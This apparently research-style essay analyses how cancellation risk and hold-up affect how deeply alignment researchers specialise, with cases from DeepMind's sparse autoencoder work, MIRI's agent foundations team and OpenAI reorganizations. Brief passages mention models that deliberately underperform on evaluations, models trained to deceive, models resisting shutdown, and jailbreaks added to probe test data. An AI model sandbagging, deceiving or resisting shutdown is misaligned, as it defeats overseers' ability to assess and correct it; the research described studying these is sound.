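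The estimate of a quarter rests on the workers' own guesses about whether a pay cut would have saved the job, and nearly two-fifths of them did not know why their employer never raised the subject. Under different assumptions, the figure ranges from 12 to 35 percent. Employers also give reasons that laid-off workers may not see. *Why Firms Lay Off Workers instead of Cutting Wages*, a survey of Danish firms by Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues, found that most could cut wages but often chose not to because they expected lower morale and more resignations. Many used layoffs to change the mix of people they employed. A research organization that closes an agenda because it wants a different kind of researcher would still close it even if Mira offered to work for less.

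Hall's *Employment Efficiency and Sticky Wages* reaches a more optimistic conclusion from flows of workers in the American labor market. Unemployment rises in modern recessions because jobs are hard to find. These recessions don't begin with a burst of layoffs, as they might if rigid wages regularly destroyed good jobs. Hall concludes that wages are rigid but that employers and workers still keep the jobs worth keeping. This evidence concerns the whole economy, though, and an organization can close a good agenda in a year when employment everywhere is rising.

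Budgets cause a separate difficulty. Mira's organization may want her computers more than it wants to save on her salary. Her salary and computing time come out of different budgets, and the person who controls the computers may be unable to accept payment in any form. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, explain why companies adopt such rigid rules. A head office that can't judge each project gives every division a fixed budget and demands returns above the actual cost of capital, so that managers can't keep expanding the projects they personally depend on. The same rules also shelve some good projects, so some excessive cancellation may result from stopping the work that managers promote for their own benefit.

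Finally, the person who cancels an agenda may not bear any of the loss. A research director who moves Mira's team to a product gets credit for the product. She doesn't bear the loss of the months of study that the team can no longer use, and she may not suffer if the organization loses a good agenda. The risk also depends on who made the promises. Shleifer and Vishny observe that employees often trust an executive more than the company, and mention Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left. A successor who never promised Mira anything has little personal reputation to lose by closing her agenda.

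### Threats to cancel

An organization can also threaten cancellation to get better terms, for example by telling Mira it will close the agenda unless she accepts less pay or spends half her time on other work. If the organization has no better use for its resources, it would lose about 17.9 units by carrying out the threat, so Mira has good reason to doubt it. The threat still gives the organization some power because a breakdown would hurt her too. Her bargaining share β already reflects this, so the threat is part of hold-up, while *s* measures only how often the agenda actually ends.

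Caballero and Hammour make a similar point about strikes, which put pressure on an employer only because replacing the strikers is costly. A threat to close the agenda puts pressure on Mira only because her skill is worth less elsewhere.

Hold-up is hard to find in an organization's records. If a threat to cancel an agenda works, the agenda continues under the same name and with the same staff, so the hold-up won't appear in a count of canceled agendas. By contrast, a foundation that runs out of money may close five agendas without having bargained with anyone.

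Researchers' reports of feeling insecure can't show whether they face hold-up. Lewin-Solomons (2004), in *Market-induced Asset Specificity*, notes that contract suppliers often feel vulnerable to hold-up even when their equipment would serve any customer, and often feel most vulnerable when the equipment will soon wear out. Standard theory predicts the opposite in both cases. A researcher who reports feeling insecure in a survey may be worried about her rent or her visa, neither of which depends on how specialized she is.

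Empty threats can also do harm if Mira believes them. Suppose she has heard so many that she thinks the chance of continuation is 0.3 when it is really 0.6. She then studies for about four months instead of 5.1. Because the loss comes from a mistaken belief, the organization could recover that extra month by telling her the true chance, if she still trusts it.

### The value of waiting

In the formula, Mira chooses her depth once, before she knows whether the agenda will last. She could instead study for three months, which is worthwhile even if she ends up doing other work, and decide on the rest once she finds out what will happen to the agenda. If the agenda is safe, ten months of study is best for her and the organization, with a joint gain of 50 units. If not, she stops at three months, for a gain of 4.5. The average gain is 31.8 units, compared with 25.9 for the best choice she could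 make in advance.

Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting. As Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, explains, a firm that invests now gives up the chance to learn more about the likely returns, and this is a real cost of investing. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that the usual rule, to invest whenever the benefits exceed the costs, leaves this cost out. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, treat the subject at book length. The same question arises for people who choose how far to specialize, a subject that Grossman and Shapiro (1982), in *A Theory of Factor Mobility*, took up. (This is Gene Grossman, not the Sanford Grossman who studied ownership.)

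Mira and the organization both gain from her waiting as long as the delay doesn't reduce the value of depth too much. In the example, waiting is worthwhile if a month of depth, when she acquires it, is still worth at least 9 of its original 10 units inside the agenda. An observer during the delay would see that she had studied for only three months and might conclude that she was avoiding the agenda, even though she might be about to study it for seven more.

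Hold-up makes waiting less valuable to Mira. If the agenda proved safe, she would study for only 6.5 months because she would still expect to bargain. Waiting raises her own expected gain by just 1.5 units.

Waiting to learn an agenda's skills helps a researcher only if information about its prospects will arrive without her help. That is true of a market forecast for a new product, but the prospects of a small research agenda often depend on results that only people who know it deeply can produce. If all five members of a team wait to see whether the work succeeds before learning the skills, it will probably fail. The organization also has a reason to wait before closing an agenda, because once the team has scattered, training another would take months or years.

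### Risk aversion

Most people prefer a steady income, but the calculations so far assume that an uncertain payoff averaging 10 units is as good as a certain 10. After five months of study, Mira expects her skill to bring her 32.5 units if the agenda continues and 15 if it ends, which is 25.5 on average. Suppose she would accept a certain 23.7 instead. If her dislike of risk grows with the variance of her pay, she will study for about 4.4 months instead of 5.1.

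Giving Mira a larger bargaining share hardly increases her study time in this case. If she received the whole specific surplus, five months of study would get her 50 units if the agenda continued, but still only 15 if it ended. Each month of study would increase both her potential gain and her potential loss. With the same risk aversion, she would study for about 4.5 months, almost exactly as long as she does with half the surplus. Without risk aversion, the same change would increase her study time from 5.1 months to 7.2.

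Mira's caution is a loss only if someone else could bear the risk more easily. Cubas, Silos and Soini (2021), in *Risk and the Misallocation of Human Capital*, find that competitive markets put too few people into jobs with uncertain earnings when workers are risk-averse and can't insure themselves. An organization with twenty agendas can bear the failure of one much more easily than a researcher who has only her own. If it could insure Mira against cancellation, the best depth would again be 7.2 months, and the months she gives up out of fear would be a further loss that no change in bargaining terms would recover. A small nonprofit with one agenda and one grant can't bear the risk any more easily than Mira can.

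### Skill as protection against cancellation

The analysis has also assumed that Mira can't change the chance of cancellation, but if deep skills make an agenda harder to stop, she may invest too much in them. Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers put too much of their company's money into assets that only they can run well, because this makes them costly to replace and shareholders pay for it. They apply the idea to any employee who values the job, such as a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) model division managers who act to make the company less likely to sell their divisions. Mira has less reason to overinvest, because she gives up some of her own engineering skill to gain depth. In the example, the organization would turn down the other work, worth 32 units, in its own interest once its half of the surplus exceeded 32 units.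 Mira would have to study for a little over nine months to reach that point, and she would not do so for pay alone. But she would if losing the agenda also meant upheaval, such as moving to another city, that was as bad for her as losing more than about 9 units. She would then study slightly longer than the 8.6 months that are best for both. In practice, uncertainty may still reduce investment by more than self-protection increases it. *Specific Human Capital Investment and Turnover Under Uncertainty* (Bai and Wang, 1994) models a worker who acquires specific skill in order to be kept on, and finds that uncertainty about productivity lowers that investment under fairly mild conditions. Overinvestment seems most likely where the organization pays for it, as when a researcher spends a salaried year building experimental software that only she can operate.

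## Which alignment skills lose value when an agenda ends

Nobody seems to have measured the outside share λ, or the chance *s* that an agenda continues, for any real line of alignment research. But researchers have described their work in enough detail to show which parts would be useful elsewhere. Google DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have also publicly explained why they cut back or ended an agenda.

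### Sorting the skills

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one. It represents each signal as a combination of a few units, called latents, chosen from a very large set. Researchers hope each latent will stand for one concept a person can recognize.

Much of this work is ordinary engineering and experimental practice. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described how it ran its experiments in JAX, a software library for numerical computing, and noted that the advice was not specific to sparse autoencoders. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* lists the importance of strong baselines as a lesson from the research. Promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a simpler method that did as well. Checking results against strong baselines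 is useful in any experimental field.

Other knowledge has no obvious use outside the agenda. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change of course in a 2025 update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to adapt autoencoders to chat models by retraining some from scratch, adjusting others, and resetting a fraction of the latents in the hope that these would pick up concepts specific to chat. A researcher who does this for two years learns when a reset helps and which latents only look meaningful, but she has little use for that knowledge if she moves to a team that doesn't use autoencoders.

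In agent foundations, the general skills are mathematical. Someone who can prove theorems in logic and probability can use that ability in a university department or in other theoretical work. The agenda-specific part is knowledge of problems that few other people study. Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI's team, describes his main research program, Tiling Agents, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). The program is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. A researcher who spends years on that question learns which definitions have failed and why, but another employer would rarely pay for that knowledge.

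The learning-theoretic agenda is an extreme case. Its researchers want a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems, and they have developed their own variant of probability theory, infra-Bayesianism, to build it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of three people work on the agenda full time, and lists four funders. A specialist who lost one funder could apply to the other three, but she would have almost nobody to work with if her few colleagues left.

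Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or complete long tasks without supervision. Most of the skills are general. Evaluators design experiments, write software in which AI agents attempt tasks, and compare the results with those of human experts. Some evaluators were trained in a field such as virology and can return to it. The agenda-specific skills include judging whether success on a test indicates real danger and detecting when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

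| Agenda | General skill | Agenda-specific skill | Organization-specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Training neural networks, comparing methods fairly | Tuning autoencoders, recognizing faulty latents | Internal data and training software |
| Agent foundations | Logic, probability, proof | Particular formal problems and past attempts at them | Unpublished results |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Software for AI agents, experimental design, subject knowledge | Interpreting test results as evidence of danger | The company's own risk thresholds and unreleased models |

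On this sorting, λ is probably lowest in agent foundations and highest in evaluation. Publication moves some knowledge out of the last column. Google DeepMind released a large set of its autoencoders as Gemma Scope, so a researcher who knows their faults can use that knowledge at another organization, but she can't do the same with her knowledge of the internal chat data the team also relied on.

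People can overestimate λ if they look at a researcher's whole career, because that includes general skills as well as agenda-specific ones. Suppose half the value of Mira's training is general skill and the other half is agenda-specific skill with an outside share of 0.3. If her agenda ends, she keeps 65 percent of the total, and a new employer might reasonably conclude that her skills transfer well. But she is deciding whether to spend one more month on the agenda, and she would keep only 30 percent of the value that month adds.

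Evaluators also face a loss that neither λ nor *s* captures. A test stops being informative once every new model passes it, so detailed knowledge of that test can become worthless even while the agenda is growing. An employer's promise to continue the agenda would not prevent this loss.

### When other organizations keep the agenda

Suppose a second organization also pursues Mira's agenda and would pay 8 units a month for her skill in it. As before, that skill is worth 10 units a month at her own organization and 3 in other work. While both organizations are active, she gets the 8 she could earn at the rival plus half of the remaining 2, or 9 units a month.

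The chance that her own organization cancels the agenda is still 0.4. If the rival always continues, she can then move there and earn 8, so she studies for

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6 months.

If the two organizations always stop together, she has to fall back on other work at 3, and she studies for

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 months.

The best depths are 9.2 and 7.2 months, so hold-up reduces her best depth by 0.6 months in both cases, compared with 2.1 months without a rival. A rival therefore improves her bargaining position even if it would abandon the agenda on the same day as her employer, but it protects her against cancellation only if it would continue the agenda.

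Whether organizations stop an agenda together depends on why they stop. A published negative result reaches every team in the field at once, whereas a reorganization at one company gives the others no reason to stop. Capability evaluators seem well protected against all organizations stopping at once. Arb Research puts their number at more than 100 and describes their funders as basically everyone, including Google, Microsoft and governments. It also lists legal obligations for five large AI companies, all under California's SB 53 and four also under the European Union's code of practice. These obligations probably give the companies some reason to keep evaluators even after executives lose interest.

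### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed mainly to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science behind them. In 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority "for the moment" but would keep using them as a tool.

The decision followed a test of whether autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods could not. The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in chatbot requests. A detector would be most valuable if it still worked on requests unlike those in its training data. The researchers thought autoencoders might have an advantage there, because a detector based on a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to rely on accidental features of the training examples.

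They used Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and deliberately made the task hard. They added jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards, to some harmful requests. They embedded harmful text in innocent tasks, such as counting the words in it. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others that included new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals directly, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, it fit them and did well on similar requests, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to discard relevant information, because linear probes did worse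 on the reconstructed signals than on the originals.

The autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues notice accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as endings in brackets. But they thought they could probably have found these without autoencoders, given more time.

One failed application would not have been enough to change the team's direction. Smith and colleagues write that negative results from other projects also influenced them, including *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In that project too, autoencoders seemed good at finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data until simple alternatives achieved similar results. The two projects are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Later evidence has also been unfavorable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov,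 Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial test in which the correct features were known in advance, and the autoencoders recovered 9 percent of them. A real language model may not contain a comparable set of correct features, so the figure doesn't apply directly to real models.

This is closest to the situation in Mira's example where early results show that the method doesn't work. The results made agenda-specific skill less valuable even to researchers who stayed, because a method that needs few resources and little special training did the job better. The account doesn't mention hold-up. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field has put too much into autoencoders, but a field can have too many people working on a method even if each has learned less of it than would be best.

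The team members who announced the change mentioned no notice period or job losses, and they planned to move to other interpretability problems. These included model diffing, which compares a model before and after further training, and the study of models deliberately trained to deceive. Arb Research's list of the year's publications shows that they made this move. It includes work by Lewis Smith and Nanda on the difficulty of evaluating deception detectors, by Nanda on comparing models, and by Nanda and Rajamanoharan on why some models resist being shut down. Arb Research's page on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes an agenda that applies existing interpretability skills to concrete safety problems, and lists Nanda among its researchers.

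This suggests that the team's general skills and its broader knowledge of how to study the inside of a network kept their value well after the move. It is weaker evidence about λ for autoencoder skills, because a list of papers can't show how much of the old knowledge the team used in its new papers, or how many more it would have written if the old agenda had worked.

Work on the agenda also continued elsewhere. In the same year, Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people were working full time on sparse coding, the wider family of methods that includes autoencoders, and listed 44 outputs. A specialist who wanted to continue still had places to apply. Smith and colleagues also said they might return to autoencoders if someone made progress on the main problems. If a canceled agenda had a one-in-five chance of restarting in time for Mira to use her skill, the average value of a month of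 depth after cancellation would rise from 3 units to 4.4, before she and the organization divide it.

### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013. In June 2024, it announced that its agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and that the team's members would continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024).

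Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two MIRI leaders who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time, because AI capabilities were advancing so quickly. MIRI praised the team's work and did not claim that the mathematics was wrong. It had already made public communication and policy change its top priority.

A research program that needs fifteen years is worth much less to an organization that expects to need the answer in five. The organization can have a sound reason to stop even if the researchers' agenda-specific skills are as good as ever and they have made steady progress. Whether MIRI's reason was sound depends on a forecast of AI progress, and informed people disagree about that forecast.

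A shortage of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) projected that its $16 million in reserves would last just over two years, although it called its future funding much more uncertain than before.

Neither Demski nor MIRI says when the decision became final, so it is hard to establish how much notice the researchers had. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) still described the organization as supporting various technical research programs, and the public announcement came on June 14, about two weeks before the team left. The researchers knew earlier that their future was in doubt. Demski writes that much of his research time in the first half of the year went into the decision process and, later, into job and grant applications.

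MIRI's leaders also considered keeping the team but changing its focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. The second option resembles the renegotiated deal that could have saved Mira's agenda, because the team would have had to find donors for its own work but would have stayed within an institution. MIRI concluded that parting ways made the most sense and didn't explain why. Without knowing what the arrangement would have cost, an outsider can't tell whether a worthwhile deal fell through or MIRI was right to refuse it.

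A little over a month after losing his job, Demski still had no funding. He had applied for grants, looked for jobs, and set up a page where readers could support him directly, but for the time being he had mostly set aside his worries about money and returned to research. One commenter on MIRI's announcement suggested that separation might eventually help the research, since groups that disagree with MIRI's politics could now fund it more easily.

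Demski nevertheless expected to continue working on agent foundations, and several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to. The 2025 review lists further work on the theory of concepts by both him and Garrabrant, so their expertise remained useful for research after the organization stopped paying for it. Mira's λ combines a skill's research value with the income it brings, because the example assumes the two are equal. For an independent researcher, they can differ greatly. If λ measures only income, it may be close to zero for a year while she does some of her best work.

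Mira also loses the three months she spends looking for funding. This loss affects how deeply she chooses to specialize only if specializing changes how long the search takes. Specialists seem likely to need longer than engineers to find a position, because the field has few employers.

Demski also came to dislike secret research. He thinks it progresses more slowly because researchers get less feedback, and he hoped to work more openly in future. Secrecy can weaken a researcher's outside offers, but Demski doesn't say that it made funding harder to find.

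### Reorganizations at OpenAI

Google DeepMind and MIRI both named the research they were giving up. OpenAI's reorganizations in 2026 are harder to interpret because they concern teams rather than research agendas. Breaking up a team ends an agenda only if people stop doing the work, and a company can end an agenda while keeping the team by giving its members other work.

OpenAI described its former Mission Alignment team as a support function and said that the members were doing similar work elsewhere. If so, only the team and its name ended. The team may never have had a research agenda in the sense used here, and its members would have lost few specialized skills by moving. But "similar work" is the company's description, and it could mean a full-time job or an afternoon a week. Someone who used to work on a question every day and now has one afternoon a week for it has lost most of her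 chance to use what she knows about it.

The Preparedness team matters more for research skills, because its field is the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded the team, but whether the team still exists doesn't settle whether the agenda ended. Without the team, the agenda would continue at OpenAI as long as other employees tested new models for the same dangers with similar methods. If the team does still exist, the agenda could have shrunk because the team lost staff and computing time. In either case, an evaluator has some protection because several other organizations need her skills.

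In July, OpenAI merged safety into research. No agenda has to end because of the merger, but it may change *s* for many agendas at once if the same managers now choose between safety projects and work that makes models more capable. Those managers could move safety researchers to product work more easily than before. They could also give those researchers earlier access to new models and more computing time, which would make the agendas more productive and harder to abandon.

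Outsiders have little evidence in such cases. Arb Research's review for 2025 found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only one researcher's personal views, and no named successor to Superalignment, the alignment team the company disbanded in 2024. The review also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he can rarely get anybody to work on anything because researchers choose for themselves. If that is accurate, an agenda there could outlast several teams, or disappear when two people change their minds. The best evidence would be what former team members publish afterwards. Outsiders can follow the DeepMind researchers from autoencoders to their next problems in this way.

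### How often agendas stop

Estimating *s* requires knowing how many agendas stop in a typical year and how many could have stopped. The closest thing to a census is the annual *Shallow review*. In the review's *Methodology*, Arb Research counts about 70 agendas for the year to November 2025. It groups papers and posts into one agenda if they share methods or aims, or have the same leaders and collaborators. It moves agendas it knows to be inactive to a list called the Graveyard, after checking most of them with people involved.

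The 2025 Graveyard has two entries, "Science of Evals" and "Half of FAIR including JEPA" (part of Meta's AI laboratory and a type of model developed there). Two stops among roughly 70 agendas would be a rate of about 3 percent a year. With so few stops, the true rate could be anywhere from less than half a percent to about 10 percent, even if the count were perfect.

The count is also rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and its categories change from year to year as it splits and merges agendas. An agenda that ends in June will usually have published something earlier in the year, so it still looks active. The DeepMind team's announcement that it was cutting back on autoencoders appears among the company's outputs for 2025. Sparse coding is not in the Graveyard, because dozens of people elsewhere still work on it.

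Comparing successive editions doesn't solve the problem. Reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). It left out social-instinct AGI, which had been in the 2023 edition. A researcher still working on that agenda commented that it was missing, and the editors put it back. Anyone counting missing agendas before his comment would have wrongly recorded this one as ended. Listed entries can also contain errors. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that the three outputs listed for their group had working links but titles that seemed invented.

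The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, complained that the field had no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned and which they had merely renamed. One of its editors also wrote there that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. If that means at most one in ten survived, then at least 37 percent stopped each year on average. He was probably describing a general impression, and some old agendas may have continued under other names.

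The two figures, 3 and 37 percent, are too far apart to give a defensible yearly rate. Both also concern whole agendas, whereas Mira's *s* is the chance that her own organization continues. To estimate *s*, someone would have to list each organization's agendas separately and ask its staff a year later whether the work had stopped, shrunk, moved or changed its name. The DeepMind and MIRI cases would both belong on that list, but there is no reliable total to divide them by.

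The uncertainty matters a lot to Mira. Suppose she needs the agenda to last three years. Her *s* of 0.6 then corresponds to a stopping rate of about 16 percent a year. At 3 percent, *s* would be 0.91, and she would study for 6.2 months instead of the optimal 9.4. At 37 percent, *s* would be 0.25, and she would study for 3.9 months instead of the optimal 4.8 or so.

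## Evidence that insecurity changes what people learn

Mira's formula predicts that she will learn less if her agenda becomes less likely to continue or if she expects to keep less of what her skill is worth. A direct test would vary one of these factors at a time for people who are learning something difficult, then measure what they know. Economists and political scientists have mostly used quicker substitutes, such as laboratory experiments that last an afternoon and comparisons between places with different dismissal laws.

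### Unemployment risk and insurance

In *Unemployment Insurance, Risk, and the Acquisition of Specific Skills*, Ahlquist and Ansell (2023) ran the closest test. They recruited 240 people for laboratory sessions and 454 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person could invest in a skill that raised earnings at one task but might become obsolete. Ahlquist and Ansell randomly assigned people a 10 or 25 percent risk of unemployment, along with insurance that replaced none, a quarter or three quarters of their earnings.

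Going from no insurance to the most generous level raised the share of people who invested by about 15 percentage points, and the true effect probably lies between 6 and 24. But raising the risk from 10 to 25 percent changed the share by less than one point, averaged over the insurance levels. Ahlquist and Ansell called the evidence of a response to risk weak in an early version of the paper.

The table gives the share who invested in each group, as a difference in percentage points from uninsured people at the lower risk.

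| Insurance | 10 percent risk | 25 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −9 |
| A quarter of earnings | −3 | +5 |
| Three quarters of earnings | +9 | +12 |

The average response to risk is close to zero because it combines opposite responses. Among people with no insurance, the higher risk lowered investment by 9 points, the direction Mira's formula predicts. Among the best insured, it raised investment by 3 points. Neither difference is reliable by itself. After Ahlquist and Ansell corrected for the number of comparisons, only one pair of groups clearly differed. At the higher risk, the investment rate was 21 points higher among people with generous insurance than among people with none.

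The pattern still fits the theory fairly well. In Ahlquist and Ansell's model, benefits are a fraction of a worker's previous earnings, so workers who invested in skills collect higher benefits. Insurance therefore preserves part of the skill's return after job loss, much as the outside share λ does for Mira. It should matter more to people who are more likely to need it, with an effect roughly two and a half times as large at a 25 percent risk as at 10 percent. In the experiment, generous insurance raised investment by 21 points at the higher risk and 9 points at the lower, a ratio of about 2.3. With groups this small, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

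The weak response to risk is only limited evidence against the argument. If Mira's chance of losing the agenda rose from 10 to 25 percent, she would cut her study only from about 6.2 months to 5.6. The experiment could have missed an effect of that size, because its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 8.

This experiment tests cancellation risk. Nobody in the model bargains with the worker after she has invested, so hold-up can't explain the results. Because workers in the model pay nothing for insurance, it raised the average return on the skill as well as making their income steadier, so even people who didn't mind risk had a reason to invest more. But the more risk-averse subjects invested less often, which suggests that uncertainty put some of them off.

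A larger limitation is that the subjects acquired their skill with a single yes-or-no decision. Mira has to decide how far to go in a subject that takes months to learn, and she may change her mind along the way. An experiment can show that people are more willing to pay for a protected skill than an unprotected one, but not whether they would stop studying after five months or seven.

People with a specific skill may also hold out for a job that uses it when they could take other work. Between a sixth and a third of the laboratory subjects who lost their jobs turned down at least one round of work, but Ahlquist and Ansell found no evidence that generous insurance made them more likely to do so. Insurance in the experiment therefore encouraged investment without noticeably lengthening unemployment, although losing a job for a few rounds is very different from living on benefits for a year.

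### Threats of dismissal

Risk had a clearer effect on how hard Ahlquist and Ansell's subjects worked. Those facing the higher risk gave about one fewer correct answer per round, out of an average of roughly 13. *Firing Threats and Tenure* (Corgnet, Hernán-Gonzalez and Rassenti, 2013) reports an experiment with the opposite result, in which workers whose boss could fire them produced more than twice as much as workers whose jobs were safe.

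Corgnet and colleagues put 170 students at an American university into organizations of ten, each with one boss and nine workers. The workers did the tedious job of adding up tables of 36 numbers without a calculator, and could browse the internet whenever they liked. In one version of the experiment, they received a fixed wage and couldn't be fired. In another, the wage was the same but the boss could fire one worker after each of the second, third and fourth periods. In a third, workers couldn't be fired and kept all the money they earned from the tables.

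| Over the first four periods | Fixed wage, safe job | Fixed wage, boss can fire | Workers keep what they earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output per worker (correct tables, less half a table for each error) | 8.2 | 19.8 | 24.4 |
| Share of time at the task | 50.8% | 89.1% | 90.7% |

The two experiments probably got different results because workers could reduce their risk in only one of them. Ahlquist and Ansell set the chance of unemployment themselves, so working harder couldn't save anyone's job, whereas Corgnet's workers could protect themselves by producing more than their colleagues. Working harder would do little to prevent the cancellation of Mira's agenda, which depends mostly on whether the research direction works out and what else the organization wants to do with its computers. But if the organization plans to keep half the team, she is competing with her teammates and may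 well work harder.

An insecure researcher's extra work might not deepen her skills, however. Workers under threat of dismissal spent about as much time at the task as workers who kept their own earnings, yet they completed about a fifth fewer tables. Corgnet and colleagues explain this as impression management. A capable worker could match a slower colleague's output in less time, then stay at the task screen doing little so that the boss wouldn't see her browsing. About 55 percent of the workers under threat also deliberately excluded the boss from their messages, compared with 7 percent of workers in organizations where nobody could be fired.

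A research director can count papers and observe weekend attendance, but usually can't see how well someone understands a field. A researcher who fears dismissal therefore has a reason to move time from slow study to work that produces visible results quickly. Corgnet and colleagues did not test this shift, since their task was adding numbers, which requires almost no new skill. Their experiment shows that insecurity can raise output, and that the increase can overstate how productively people are working.

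The gain also disappeared in the fifth and last period, when nobody could be fired. Output fell to about the level of organizations that had never used the threat of firing. A gain from learning a faster way to add the tables would have lasted longer, because workers would still have known the method, but workers who had only been trying to keep their jobs could go back to the internet.

The bosses in Corgnet's study could dismiss a worker for any reason. *Job security and long-term investment* (Charness, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues, 2017) studies contracts that limit that power. Workers in its experimental labor market could also put money into a long-term project to increase their income. According to a seminar abstract from Toulouse School of Economics (2014), an early version compared three contracts: one that ran for a single period at a time, one that was permanent, and one that renewed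 automatically if the worker had supplied the effort the firm asked for.

The third contract protects a worker from arbitrary dismissal but still gives her a reason to work. It led to more lasting employment and higher overall productivity. Charness and colleagues also found that workers in lasting jobs seemed to have a safer setting for completing long-term projects.

The connection also ran in the other direction. When long-term projects were available, workers put in more effort than purely selfish people would. In their 2016 working paper, Charness and colleagues concluded that investing in a project led workers to perform better. In the published article, they instead point to the longer employment relationships that formed when projects were available. In either version, workers with a long-term project made better employees, a benefit that Mira's formula leaves out.

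This experiment provides better evidence about long horizons than about specific skills. The project was a financial investment outside the job, so the employer had nothing to take through bargaining, and changing employers did not make the worker less skilled. Workers and firms partly chose how long jobs lasted, and reliable workers may have been more likely both to keep their jobs and to finish their projects. The comparison between contracts is therefore more informative than the comparison between long and short jobs.

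### Hold-up and promises

An experiment on hold-up has to let one person invest and another decide what to pay for the result. Ellingsen and Johannesson did this with students at the Stockholm School of Economics in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004). One student, the investor, could spend 60 Swedish kronor to create 100. Her partner then proposed how to divide the 100, and she could accept or reject the proposal. If she rejected it, both got nothing and she lost her 60. The pairs were anonymous and played once.

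If both students cared only about money, the partner would offer almost nothing and the investor would accept, since a krona is better than none. The investor would expect this and keep her 60 kronor. In Mira's terms, both λ and β would be close to zero.

The students were kinder than that, but most still didn't invest. Without communication, 14 of 40 investors spent the money. Their partners offered 48.6 kronor on average, much more than selfish people would offer but too little to cover the cost. Those who invested lost about 13 kronor on average. Three of them rejected their offers, which destroyed the whole 100 kronor each time. Across all 40 pairs, the average net gain was 6.5 kronor per pair, out of a possible 40.

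Two further versions let one student send a written message. In one, the investor could send it with her decision, and in the other, the partner could send it before the investor decided.

| | No messages | Investor writes | Partner writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Share who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer (kronor) | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Investor's average profit (kronor) | −12.9 | −6.4 | +8.8 |

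In their messages, investors tended to threaten to reject a poor offer, and partners tended to promise a fair one. Investment rose in both cases, though the rise after partners' messages could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that partners always kept their promises, while investors rarely carried out their threats. The average investor made money only when the partner wrote.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference by assuming that people like both equal outcomes and keeping their word. A partner who has promised a fair split satisfies both preferences by paying it. Suppose an investor has threatened to reject anything below 80 kronor, and her partner offers 60. If she accepts, she breaks even and her partner gets 40. If she keeps her word and rejects the offer, she loses 60 and her partner gets nothing, which is a more unequal result. Concern for fairness therefore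 makes promises more believable and threats less so.

The results also cast doubt on the assumption in Mira's formula that the organization ignores the engineering skill she gave up while studying. In the version without messages, the most common offer was 80 kronor, which refunds the investor's 60 and splits the remaining 40 equally. If Mira's organization did the same, it would first compensate her for the lost skill and then split the net gain equally. Her half would be largest when the net gain was largest, so she would study for the full ten months. She would end up 25 units better off instead of about 21, and the organization would get 25 instead of about 23.

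The students could calculate such an offer because both knew that the investment had cost 60. Mira's employer doesn't know what she would otherwise have learned in the months she spent on the agenda, and she has an incentive to exaggerate it. Even knowing the cost, only four of the 14 partners made the offer. A norm of refunding costs may therefore explain why some organizations suffer less from hold-up than the formula predicts, but it is a poor basis for assuming that the problem goes away.

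Giving the investor a better bargaining position didn't solve the problem either. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) instead had both students name the amount they wanted, and each received it only if the two demands were compatible. This rule treats them equally and allows some outcomes that would make investing worthwhile. Without communication, investment was still low, and the students often made incompatible demands. A message from either student helped, and when the two did coordinate, they mostly reached a fair division.

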